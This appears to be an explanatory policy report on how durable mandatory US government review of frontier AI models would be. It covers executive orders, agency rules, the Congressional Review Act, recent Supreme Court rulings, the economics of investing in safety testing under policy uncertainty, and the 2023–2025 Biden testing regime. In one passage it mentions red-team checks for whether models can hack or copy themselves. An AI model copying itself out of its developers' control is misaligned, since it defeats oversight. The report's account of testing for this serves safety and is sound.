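# Would mandatory US review of AI models survive a change of administration, and what do policy reversals do to safety testing?

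## What model review is and how a new administration can undo it

Mandatory model review legally requires developers to submit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for evaluation by or on behalf of the government before release. The government can then delay or block the release. Evaluators look for dangers such as help with building weapons or breaking into computer systems. Since 2023, US federal policy has moved towards this kind of testing, away from it and back again, so developers have reason to ask how long any requirement will last. Safety testing takes staff, tools and outside auditors, and a company may regret the expense if the requirement disappears. How easily a new administration can undo the requirement depends largely on its legal form.

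Review in this sense is narrower than AI oversight in general. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or file something, such as test results or an accident report, but the developer may release the model whatever the document contains. Under voluntary testing, a developer chooses to give government evaluators access and can withdraw. Licensing goes further than most forms of review because nobody may carry on the activity without permission, though a review with an open-ended power to block works much like a licence for each model. If the government does nothing, a product that needs a licence stays off the market, whereas under a review with a deadline, the developer may release the model once the deadline passes. An administration that dislikes such a review can therefore easily let models through by not acting.

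### Legal forms and how each one ends

A federal review requirement could take any of four forms.

| Legal form | Who can end it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Either the company or the agency | Reputation, and little else |
| Executive order (a president's instruction to agencies) | Any later president, or the same one | A signature |
| Agency rule (a binding regulation made under a statute) | The agency, a court or Congress | Public comment, a reasoned explanation, lawsuits |
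| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Normally 60 votes in the Senate |

A president can amend or revoke earlier executive orders by issuing new ones, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower points out in Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Executive orders also direct federal agencies, so they can impose duties on private developers only where an existing statute provides the authority.

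Agency rules are harder to remove. The agency has to publish a proposed repeal, take public comments, answer them and issue a final rule with reasons, and opponents can then sue. According to Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, courts require the agency to explain why it is setting aside the facts on which the old policy rested, though it need not prove that the new policy is better. If the original rule came with an analysis in which benefits exceeded costs, repeal means giving up those benefits, and courts have struck down repeals and postponements that ignored this loss. The duty to explain also applies to some policies that agencies adopted less formally. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending a programme that shielded young immigrants from deportation, because the department in charge had not adequately explained its decision.

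To speed up repeals, President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to identify rules they considered unlawful and repeal them without public comment. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook*, agencies have mostly declined to skip this step, and they still took comments in the usual way on many of the most significant repeals.

A court can also strike down a rule before a new administration tries to repeal it. In *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto examined about 1,870 "major" rules, the legal category for the most consequential ones, from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. Nearly four in five never reached a court. Courts upheld about half of the rest, and the share fell from 63% for rules of the Clinton administration to 32% for rules of the first Trump administration. A developer that objects to model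 review would probably sue early, and a new administration might inherit the case. Instead of repealing the rule, which takes far more work, the new administration could then decline to appeal a loss or ask the court to put the case on hold, as the Biden administration did with lawsuits over Trump-era policies in 2021.

A statute remains law through all of this, but carrying it out takes money and staff, and Congress decides on most agency budgets every year. A review office that loses its evaluators cannot review models, even if developers are still legally required to submit them. Enforcement is also a weak point, because courts generally will not review an agency's decision not to pursue a particular violation.

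Courts enforce precise duties more readily. Davis Noll describes one case in which a court found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had unreasonably delayed a pesticide decision required by statute, and another in which the agency conceded that it had not met a legal duty to regulate coke ovens. A judge could enforce the wording "the agency shall complete an evaluation within 90 days" but not "the agency may evaluate." It is less clear who would bring the case. Developers who escape review would have no reason to sue, and an outside group would have to show that the missing evaluation harmed it in particular.

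### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can cancel an agency rule faster than it could through ordinary legislation. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must submit new rules to Congress. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval and the president signs it, the rule has no force or effect, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) explains. Disapproval cancels even provisions that have already taken effect. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the Act bars courts from reviewing what Congress does under it.

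After a disapproval, the agency may not issue a rule in "substantially the same form" unless a later law specifically authorises one. This makes disapproval more damaging than a normal repeal, which a friendlier administration could reverse with a new rulemaking. How much more damaging is uncertain, because the Act does not define "substantially the same form" and one federal appeals court has recently read the phrase narrowly. By early 2021 the Congressional Research Service had identified two disapproved rules that agencies had reissued, one from the Department of Labor and one from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

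Presidents seldom want to cancel the work of their own agencies, so the Act has mattered mainly when power changes hands. Congress normally has 60 working days to act on a rule. If its session ends before the 60 days have passed, the next session gets a fresh 60. A new president with majorities in both houses can therefore cancel rules that the previous administration finished in its last months. The Congressional Research Service estimates when this "lookback" window opens by counting back 60 days of session in the Senate and 60 legislative days in the House from the end of the session, and taking the earlier date. The window opened on 16 August in 2024, and the estimate for 2025 was 19 August. If that pattern holds, the Congress that meets in January 2029 could vote to cancel a model review rule that an agency completed after about August 2028.

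Use of the Act has grown quickly. Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, counts one disapproval enacted before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. By Ballotpedia's count (2025), Trump signed 38 of the 42 resolutions that had become law by December 2025.

Agencies can protect a rule by finishing it early. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* credits the Biden White House with doing this for its most important rules. More than 100 major rules still came out during the 2024 window without a court order forcing their timing, and Congress cancelled only two. Richard Revesz, a co-author, ran the White House office that managed the timing, so he has an interest in praising it, but the outcome is a matter of public record.

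Issuing a rule early protects it less than it used to. Nine of the 22 resolutions in 2025 targeted actions that agencies had not submitted to Congress when they took them, because they did not consider them rules. Three of these actions allowed California to set its own vehicle standards, and Congress cancelled them even though the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the Act did not apply. The other six were federal land management plans, one of them from 2022. Model review would probably depend on many documents that may or may not count as rules, such as testing protocols and guidance on which models are frontier models. If an agency never submits them, a later Congress could ask the GAO to classify them as rules and so start the period for overturning them years after they were issued.

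### What *Loper Bright* changed

For forty years federal courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. In 2022, the Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim sweeping new power over questions of great economic and political importance.

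The two decisions most threaten a review requirement that an agency bases on a general or older law. The power to hold back a product on which companies have spent billions looks like one the Court would expect Congress to grant clearly. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have hoped that courts would defer to its reading of an ambiguous law, but it no longer can.

A hostile successor can argue that the statute never allowed review, which spares it from having to support with evidence a claim that review is a bad idea. Just Security describes agencies making this kind of argument repeatedly since 2025, most prominently the EPA on climate rules, and calls it a gamble. The agency may well lose, but if the courts agree that the statute never allowed review, later administrations cannot bring it back unless Congress authorizes it.

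*Loper Bright* can also help a review regime last. Under *Chevron*, an agency could replace one reasonable reading of a law with another after a change of president, as long as it explained why. Now, if a statute clearly requires review and a court has said so, a new administration has much less room to interpret the duty away. The decision therefore increases the advantage of basing a rule on explicit legislation rather than on a stretched reading of an old law.

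### The 2026 ruling on commissions

Congress also used to be able to protect a regulator from the next president by making it a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled that case by six votes to three in a dispute over Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who wields it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The Court counts writing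 binding regulations, deciding cases inside the agency and suing companies as executive power, and a body that could block a model's release would almost certainly exercise such power. In a separate decision on the same day, the Court kept removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI commission would lack.

Congress can still shape how a commission works. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation, procedural steps required before an agency acts, a quorum, and supermajority votes that would require the agreement of at least one member from the minority party. It also warns that these requirements may leave an agency slow or unable to act, which is a serious drawback for model review. If a model may go on sale unless the commission objects, a president who wanted to end review could leave seats empty until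 the commission had too few members to object. The Court also left open whether a president may directly remove lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint, who might include whoever runs the evaluations.

### How long orders, agencies and rules have lasted

Most executive orders last longer than their reputation suggests. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, analysed orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that political disagreement between presidents helps to explain which ones are revoked. Later presidents have never formally revoked about three quarters of the nearly 6,500 orders in a version of that dataset extended to January 2021. A non-ceremonial order has about an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and a successor from the other party raises that chance by roughly 4.5 percentage points.

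Those figures make an order on model review look more durable than it would be. Presidents have revoked 21% of orders that directly move, release or set aside government property or staff, against 30% of other orders. The first group is more durable because a successor cannot put oil back in the ground or make a published secret secret again. A duty to submit each new model belongs in the second group, because it produces nothing permanent and ends as soon as a president cancels it. The counts also include many routine revocations of outdated orders, such as a single 1986 order that revoked more than 360 old ones, most of which had outlived their purpose.

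Federal agencies are terminated more often than people assume. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of the period, 251 of them (59%) had been terminated, although the article gives the figure as 62%. An earlier, much-quoted study by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but it compared agencies at two dates fifty years apart and so missed those created and terminated in between.

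Lewis then estimated what raises or lowers an agency's risk of termination in a given year. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The risk rose by about 67% under a president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation, and it roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Together, these estimates imply that a statutory agency under a president from the other party has about 0.8 times the risk of an executive-created agency under a president from the same party, so the protection from statute slightly more than offsets the effect of the change in party. If the new president's party also controls Congress, the figure rises to about 1.6. Berry, Burden and Howell, who studied federal programmes, are among the scholars who similarly link the survival of what Congress enacts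 to the party coalitions that later come to power.

The best-known numbers on the repeal of rules come from Davis Noll, who was litigation director at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity. Davis Noll tracked 278 court challenges to actions of the first Trump administration and found that the government won 65, or 23%. Earlier studies had found that agencies won around 70% of their court cases. The government won 13 of the 79 cases about loosening regulation and 6% of the cases about rules that only postponed an earlier rule.

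Critics interviewed by The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) objected that the tally treated a case as lost if the court found any flaw, even if the policy went ahead. Davis Noll partly answers this objection by reporting that the win rate remains 23% without the 17 split decisions. Unlike earlier studies, the tally also counts actions that agencies withdrew after someone sued, but the win rate is only 26% without them. Nearly half of the government's appeals were pending in March 2021, and the Biden administration was by then abandoning many such cases, so some of the losses were never fully tested on appeal.

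The 23% is not a reliable guide to later cases. In the second term the administration had won 41% of its cases in district courts, 45% in appeals courts and 84% in the Supreme Court, according to Above the Law's *How Trump's True Believer Judges Are Warping the Federal Courts* (2026). Those figures cover all kinds of disputes, not just deregulation, but they suggest a more favorable reception at the Supreme Court. Davis Noll's count also leaves out repeals under the Congressional Review Act and decisions not to enforce, two of the easiest ways to end a review regime.

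These averages don't give the odds for any single regime. Agencies backed by statute may last longer partly because they had broad support to begin with, in which case a law passed by a narrow vote would not give the full protection that Lewis measured. Lewis also left out advisory and research bodies and offices too small for the government's official directory, and a testing centre inside the Commerce Department may be more like those than like a regulator. Formal survival is also only a rough guide to whether an agency's work continues. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, most of its remaining work passed to a new board, while other agencies survive in name but lose their purpose. Some reversals also happen without a change of party, since in AI policy the same president has changed course. Lewis reports survival over ten and thirty years, whereas developers replace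 frontier models within months. A one-year suspension of review would not count as a termination in such data, but several generations of models could reach the public before it ended.

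## Why reversals should affect investment, and what statistical studies find

Much of what a developer spends preparing for mandatory review is a sunk cost that it cannot recover if the requirement disappears. Test software written for one agency's protocol has little resale value, and the specialists who ran it may leave. A developer that can postpone the spending until after an election may therefore prefer to wait, even if spending now would pay off on average. Economists call the gain from postponing an irreversible investment the option value of waiting. *Climate Investment Irreversibility* (Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Ben Bernanke's 1983 work and a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck.

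### The option value of waiting

Suppose a testing facility costs a developer 100 and is worth 150 if the mandate survives the next election and 30 if it does not. A developer that waits for the election result builds only if the mandate survives, but the delay costs it 20, perhaps because it has to hire evaluators in a hurry. Let p be the probability that the mandate survives.

- Building now yields 150p + 30(1 − p) − 100 = 120p − 70.
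- Waiting yields p(150 − 100 − 20) = 30p.

Building now makes money on average if p is above 0.58, but it beats waiting only if p is above 0.78. Between those values, even a developer who is indifferent to risk will wait, because waiting earns more on average. At p = 0.7, for example, building now yields an average of 14 and waiting yields 21, so the government would have to offer a subsidy of more than 7 to get the facility built before the election.

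The choice depends on the 70 that the developer loses if it builds now and the mandate is repealed, and the 20 that it loses by waiting, so the threshold is 70/(70 + 20). The 150 does not affect the choice, because if the mandate survives, the developer receives it whether it builds now or waits. A stricter mandate that makes the facility more valuable therefore does not bring construction forward unless it also makes delay more expensive.

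A developer loses less after a repeal if it can reuse the facility or would want the tests anyway. Testing may catch faults that would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, and computing hardware bought for evaluations can do other work. The table varies only what the facility is worth after a repeal.

| Value after a repeal | Building now pays off if p is above | Building now beats waiting if p is above |
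|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If the facility is worth 80 to the developer without the mandate, and the mandate has an even chance of surviving, the developer builds now. If the facility is worth 100 without the mandate, the developer loses nothing by building even if the mandate is repealed, so the election doesn't affect its decision. Reversals should therefore do the most damage to testing that only the government wants.

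The cost of delay matters as much. Raising it from 20 to 40 lowers the threshold for building now from 0.78 to 0.64. At 50 or more, waiting has no value, and the developer builds whenever p is above 0.58. A review requirement already in force could easily make delay this expensive, since a developer without test results might lose the sales from a whole generation of models. The case for waiting is stronger for spending that pays off only after the next election, such as research into better evaluation methods.

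Dani Rodrik's *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (a 1989 working paper, published as a journal article in 1991) expresses the same risk as a tax on investment. In the paper, a government introduces a reform to draw capital into a favoured sector, and investors think the reform may not last. They demand an extra return equal to the yearly probability of reversal multiplied by the costs of entering and leaving the sector. If those costs come to three quarters of the capital, a 10% yearly chance of reversal calls for an extra 7.5 percentage points of return, which Rodrik notes is two to three times a reasonable real interest rate.

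A generous but fragile policy can therefore attract less investment than a modest one that investors expect to last. In Rodrik's example, a reform raises returns by 10 percentage points but replaces a policy that faced no risk of reversal. The reform discourages investment if investors put its chance of collapse above 13.3%. If the same holds for safety testing, a limited statutory duty could prompt more spending than an ambitious executive order.

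Investors' doubts about a reform can also help cause its reversal, because a reform without investment achieves little and is easier to abandon. Michael Livermore, a law professor, describes a similar pattern in US regulation in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Impact Assessment in the Age of Partisan Volatility*. Companies that expect a change of administration have reason to sue, lobby Congress and put off compliance until they face an enforcement order. Firms that have fallen behind technically may push for repeal even though their competitors have already paid to comply. In Rodrik's model, however, an early success can outlast the policy behind it, because investors stay if leaving the sector would cost them more than the reversal does.

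### Why promises to keep a rule are hard to believe

Governments could avoid much of this by promising to keep a rule, but they often have reason to break the promise later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, known as time inconsistency, in 1977. The best policy to announce may stop being the best one after people have acted on the announcement. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain announces that it will not pay for flood defences. If people build there anyway, the government will probably protect them, and people who foresee this will build.

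A review office could run into the same difficulty. It can announce that it will block any untested model, but that threat becomes harder to carry out once a leading developer has a finished model, waiting customers and no test results. Developers who expect the office to give way have less reason to invest. In the worked example, this expectation lowers p just as an approaching election does. Time inconsistency can affect even a single administration whose goals never change. An election adds the risk that the new administration may include people who opposed the rule from the start.

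A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be hard or costly. Fabrizio (2011), in *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, suggests several ways for governments to make one. Procedural hurdles, like those for repealing an agency rule, make a policy slower to change. Governments can also tie companies to the policy through related investments, or buy the assets. For model review, buying the assets would mean having public testing facilities. The government would bear the sunk cost, but a later Congress could still refuse to fund the staff.

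A power to withhold permission can also deter the activity under review. R Street, a free-market think tank, points to the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which the Obama administration rejected, the first Trump administration approved and the Biden administration rejected again. Investors in other projects must then consider that a future president may refuse their permits. R Street acknowledges that nobody knows how many projects this has prevented.

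### When uncertainty speeds investment up

A mandate can affect spending before it exists. The worked example also applies to a rule Congress is still debating, with p as the probability that it passes. If developers expect a rush for evaluators once it passes, the cost of delay rises and some of them will build early. Under the figures above, p would still have to exceed 0.58, so a vague possibility of regulation would not be enough.

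Some kinds of policy risk also give firms a reason to invest sooner. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, observe that tax rates tend to stay constant for years and then jump sharply. Earlier models had treated uncertainty as continuous random movement, like that of a price, which gives firms a reason to wait. In the version published in 1999, they show that the chance of a sudden change makes waiting less attractive, so firms may invest sooner as tax policy becomes less certain. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty*, which models guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, similarly finds that firms are willing to invest under less favourable conditions when a price cut becomes more likely or larger.

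These results are compatible with the option-value argument, because the effect of uncertainty on investment depends largely on when the firm receives the benefit. A company collects a tax credit when it invests and usually keeps the money if the credit is later repealed. But a testing mandate makes a facility valuable only while the mandate lasts. Doubts about whether a grant for testing equipment will last would thus encourage developers to buy the equipment quickly, while doubts about the mandate would encourage them to wait.

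### A model in which weak AI rules backfire

How strict a rule is and whom it covers also affect safety spending. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, which then agree on how to split the revenue. After that, the developer invests in the system and the specialist adds to it.

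A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split evenly, and each company pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

Now the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.8. The general-purpose developer can contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist must reach 1.8 regardless. The general-purpose developer's profit rises to 3.6. The specialist's falls to 0.36, but the specialist still does better than if it left the market. The product is less safe than it was without a rule.

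Requirements on both companies can avoid this. Suppose the general-purpose developer must supply 1.2 and the final product must reach 2.2. Joint profit rises from 6 to 6.36, and with a slightly different split of the revenue, both companies earn more than they did without regulation. The requirements commit both companies to investing more, whereas each would otherwise invest too little because half of the benefit goes to the other.

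Laufer and colleagues assume that the rules stay in place, and they model commitments between companies, not between a government and its successors. Their result is still relevant to partial reversals. If a new administration dropped review for frontier developers but kept safety rules for hospitals or banks that use their models, it would create something like the arrangement that backfires. Laufer and colleagues also assume that specialists can make up for the safety work the developer leaves out. That seems doubtful for dangers such as help with building weapons, because a hospital would lack both the expertise and full access to the AI model.

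### Effects on capital spending

Most statistical studies of policy uncertainty measure general capital spending, such as spending on factories and equipment, and few measure safety spending. Much of what a developer spends on safety testing goes to salaries and outside auditors, which capital spending figures leave out. The studies are therefore more useful for testing the theory than for estimating how much AI companies would cut testing.

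The most widely used measure of policy uncertainty comes from Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), who counted newspaper articles that mention the economy, policy and uncertainty. They compared firms that depend heavily on federal purchases with firms that depend on them less, because uncertainty often rises in recessions, when firms cut investment anyway. Their data cover more than 21,000 US listed firms from 1985 to 2012. For a firm that sells a quarter of its output to the federal government, the rise in the index between 2006 and 2012 implies a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the median rate of 4.2%.

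Uncertainty about government purchases differs from uncertainty about rules. Baker and colleagues also used narrower indexes for health care policy and financial regulation. Their estimates imply that when the relevant index doubles, investment rates fall by about 0.8 percentage points at health care firms and 0.1 points at financial firms. This difference suggests that an average across industries would be a poor guide to the effect on AI developers.

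Gulen and Ion's *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016) uses the same type of index and finds a stronger effect where investment is harder to reverse, as the theory predicts. Gulen and Ion estimate that doubling policy uncertainty lowers quarterly investment rates by about 8.7% on average, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The effect grows for four or five quarters and can last for eight, after which firms catch up on postponed projects. Stokey's *Wait-and-See Investment Options Under Policy Uncertainty* models a single expected tax change and derives a similar pause in investment followed by a boom.

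The rebound is less reassuring for safety testing than for factories, because tests that a developer postpones for two years come too late for the models it releases in the meantime. A company that postpones a factory for two years loses only the output in between.

Older research found smaller effects. *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment* (Pindyck and Solimano, 1993) compared industrialised and developing countries and found that uncertainty about the profitability of capital reduced investment only moderately, and most in developing countries. This uncertainty was only weakly correlated with the usual measures of political instability, so political turmoil does not automatically make investment less predictable.

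Studies of elections can show whether investors expect companies to gain from deregulation. Donald Trump's victory in 2016 surprised most investors and made deregulation more likely. Kundu (2024), in *Impact of Regulations on Firm Value*, found that over the next ten trading days, shares in the most regulated industries earned about 4% more than shares in the least regulated ones, after adjusting for market movements and company characteristics. That difference was worth about $25 million to an average firm in the most regulated industries.

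Investors expected deregulation to help these firms, but the share prices do not show whether they expected less spending on safety. Kundu also found that heavily regulated firms in concentrated industries did worse, which fits the view that regulation protects established companies from competitors. A leading AI developer might also lose from a repeal if the review requirement had been keeping smaller rivals out.

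### Investment where policy has been unstable

Renewable energy provides a more direct test of how companies respond to a government that has reversed itself before. Between 1996 and 2001, twenty-four US states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. Many states also required utilities to buy renewable power. In *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) asked whether companies built less in response to these requirements in states that had repealed their restructuring laws than in other states.

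Additions of renewable capacity increased less after a mandate in states with a repeal. In the 2011 version, Fabrizio reports that new capacity rose from an average of 28 megawatts a year before the mandate to 204 afterwards in states without a repeal, and from 45 to 108 in states with one. Fabrizio told The Daily Free Press, Boston University's student newspaper, that the mandates had no significant effect in states with a reversal. The simple average in those states more than doubled, but that conclusion comes from regressions that account for other differences between states.

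Fabrizio also separated demand created by a state's own mandate from demand in the wider region, and found that a past repeal weakened only the investment response to the state's own mandate. This fits the worked example, in which a facility is a safer investment if it remains useful elsewhere. An AI developer would lose less from a US repeal if its tests also met the requirements of a state or a foreign government.

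Only eight states repealed their restructuring laws, and those laws were separate from the renewable mandates. Fabrizio found no sign that investment trends in these states already differed from those elsewhere, but with so few cases, other explanations remain possible. If the interpretation is right, companies judge a government by its record in related areas of policy, so reversing one policy can weaken later rules on another.

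Instability may also change the form of investment. Ceccarelli and colleagues studied business contracts for cutting carbon emissions, using about 212,000 firm-year observations. They classed supply contracts as easier to reverse than joint ventures and research partnerships. Carbon pricing alone was mainly associated with an increase in reversible deals, but in politically stable countries it was associated with an increase in irreversible ones. Emissions fell further after a firm made an irreversible investment.

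In the United States, firms made more irreversible climate investments under President Biden than under President Trump. The increase was smaller for projects that the Inflation Reduction Act, Biden's main climate law, was meant to support, and Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty over the rules. But the two administrations had very different climate policies, so stability may not explain the difference in investment. Ceccarelli and colleagues also compare countries, using an index of political stability that measures the risk that a government will be destabilised or overthrown, which is much more drastic than the repeal of a rule.

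For AI testing, the equivalent of a reversible deal would be a short contract with an outside auditor. A developer that doubted the mandate would last could use one to comply without building a permanent team. Total spending on testing might look adequate while the mandate lasted, then fall quickly after a repeal.

### Spending that resembles safety testing

Pollution control is more like safety testing than building a new factory is, because much of its benefit goes to people outside the company and regulation provides a large part of the incentive. *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (Fang, Hsu and Tsou, 2023) counts the steps that US industrial facilities took to reduce toxic waste, such as changing materials or equipment. It compares states where the last election for governor was decided by five percentage points or less with other states,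 using 152,621 yearly observations of facilities from 1991 to 2017.

A close election had no statistically significant effect on the average facility. Facilities whose parent companies had difficulty raising money did cut back, by about 1% beyond the 5 to 6% gap that the authors attribute to financial constraints in general, and their toxic releases rose. In a separate theoretical model in the paper, doubling uncertainty reduces total abatement by 6%, but the authors say they have not finished fitting that model to the data.

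The design may miss some of the effect. Fang and colleagues treat a state as uncertain from the year after a close election until the next election year. Companies already know who won when that period starts, but in the worked example the reason to wait is strongest before the vote. The study also counts steps without measuring their cost, so a cheap change in procedure can count as much as a new treatment plant.

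Wang (2022) used the same federal pollution records in *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firm Pollutant Emissions* and reached the opposite conclusion. Between 2000 and 2020, firms did more to prevent pollution and released less of it in years when newspapers published more articles about uncertain climate policy. Wang argues that firms expected higher regulatory costs and acted early to avoid them.

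Wang's theoretical model gives this argument little support, because it appears to contain a sign error. Under the standard solution to its equations, greater uncertainty makes firms wait for higher pollution costs before they install equipment. The statistical result does not depend on the model, but it has another plausible explanation. Heavy polluters also faced more penalties and enforcement when the index was high, so they may have been responding to a stricter regulator rather than to doubts about future policy.

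More recent work tries to separate the effects of uncertainty from the effects of a policy's direction. Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* (2026), written by one of the researchers, describes a study of 146 events in US climate policy. Uncertainty rose both when Congress considered a limit on emissions in 2009 and when the United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in 2017, although the two events pointed towards opposite policies. After controlling for the direction of policy, the researchers found that firms cut investment and research and development when uncertainty rose, and that firms with more at stake in climate policy made larger cuts.

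Evidence from China is mixed in the same way. *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment* uses changes in the weather, which affect air pollution and therefore the subsidies that cities give firms. Firms in cities with less predictable subsidies spent less on environmental research, applied for fewer patents and employed fewer research staff. The staffing result is especially relevant to AI because testing depends on specialists a company can move to other work. But Yue, Anderson and Liao (2025) found in *Who does not advance loses ground* that small and medium-sized firms made more environmental investments when general policy uncertainty rose, apparently to gain an advantage over competitors.

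These studies disagree about the overall effect, but several found that access to money matters. Fang and colleagues found cuts among firms that had trouble raising money, and Wang found that such firms reduced pollution less than others did. Yue and colleagues found that investment rose more at firms with fewer financial constraints. If AI developers behave similarly, doubts about a review requirement would reduce testing first at companies short of cash.

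## The first federal AI testing regime and its repeal, 2023 to early 2026

American AI developers have already been through one reversal of federal oversight. Between July 2023 and September 2024, the Biden administration built a testing regime from company promises, an executive order, two testing agreements and a proposed rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The regime was never mandatory model review, because it gave the government no power to delay or block a release. The only part that clearly bound developers was a compulsory survey in January 2024. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a review requirement is removed, but it involves the same companies that a future requirement would cover.

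### What the regime asked of developers

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their AI systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also lists promises to share information about risks, report publicly on what the companies' systems could and could not do, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model.

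The White House's more detailed *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) followed in September. Companies committed to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Testers would check whether a model could help users with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it could hack or copy itself, and whether it posed social harms such as bias. Companies would also publish their safety evaluations for each significant new model, leaving out details too dangerous to disclose.

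These promises covered only models more powerful overall than the company's own best existing model, so a smaller or cheaper release could fall outside them. They set no minimum amount of testing and no deadline for publishing results. A voluntary commitment also carries no penalty of its own. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), suggested that a company that broke its word might face action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The offence would then be misleading the public, so a company that had promised nothing could release an untested model freely.

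Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had more legal force because it drew on the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law lets the president demand information from companies about industries that national defence depends on. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers to report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-team test results. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

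The order required developers to report tests but did not clearly require them to run any. Until the government wrote testing guidance, developers had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on dangers such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, so a company that had done none would have had little to report.

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. On 11 September, the bureau proposed in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, to make the survey a regular requirement. Each quarter, companies would notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold, or any very large computing cluster, that they planned for the next six months. They would then have 30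 days to answer its questions.

By the bureau's estimates, the reporting burden was small. It expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify, and it noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold. It put the extra work at 5,000 hours a year across the industry, or about two and a half full-time jobs. That estimate excludes the tests themselves, whose cost would depend on how many a developer chose to run.

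The bureau justified the rule as a way to find out whether the defence industry could obtain and rely on AI models, which kept the rule close to the wording of the Defense Production Act. But a power to collect information about an industry does not obviously include a power to hold back its products, and after *Loper Bright* a court would be unlikely to read it that broadly. A true review requirement would probably have needed a new statute even if Biden's party had stayed in office.

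The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. Finishing it might not have helped, because the Congressional Review Act's lookback window had opened almost four weeks before the bureau published its proposal, so Congress could have cancelled a final version in 2025. The Act would then have barred later administrations from issuing a similar rule, an option that leaving the rule unfinished kept open.

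The testing agreements came closer to model review. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a new centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. But the agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and either company could have released a model over the institute's objections.

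### The repeal and what survived it

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office with Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He confirmed this in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed together with the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also names Order 14148, but Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, attributes the revocation to Order 14179. That order followed three days later and dealt with the actions that agencies had already taken under Biden's order.

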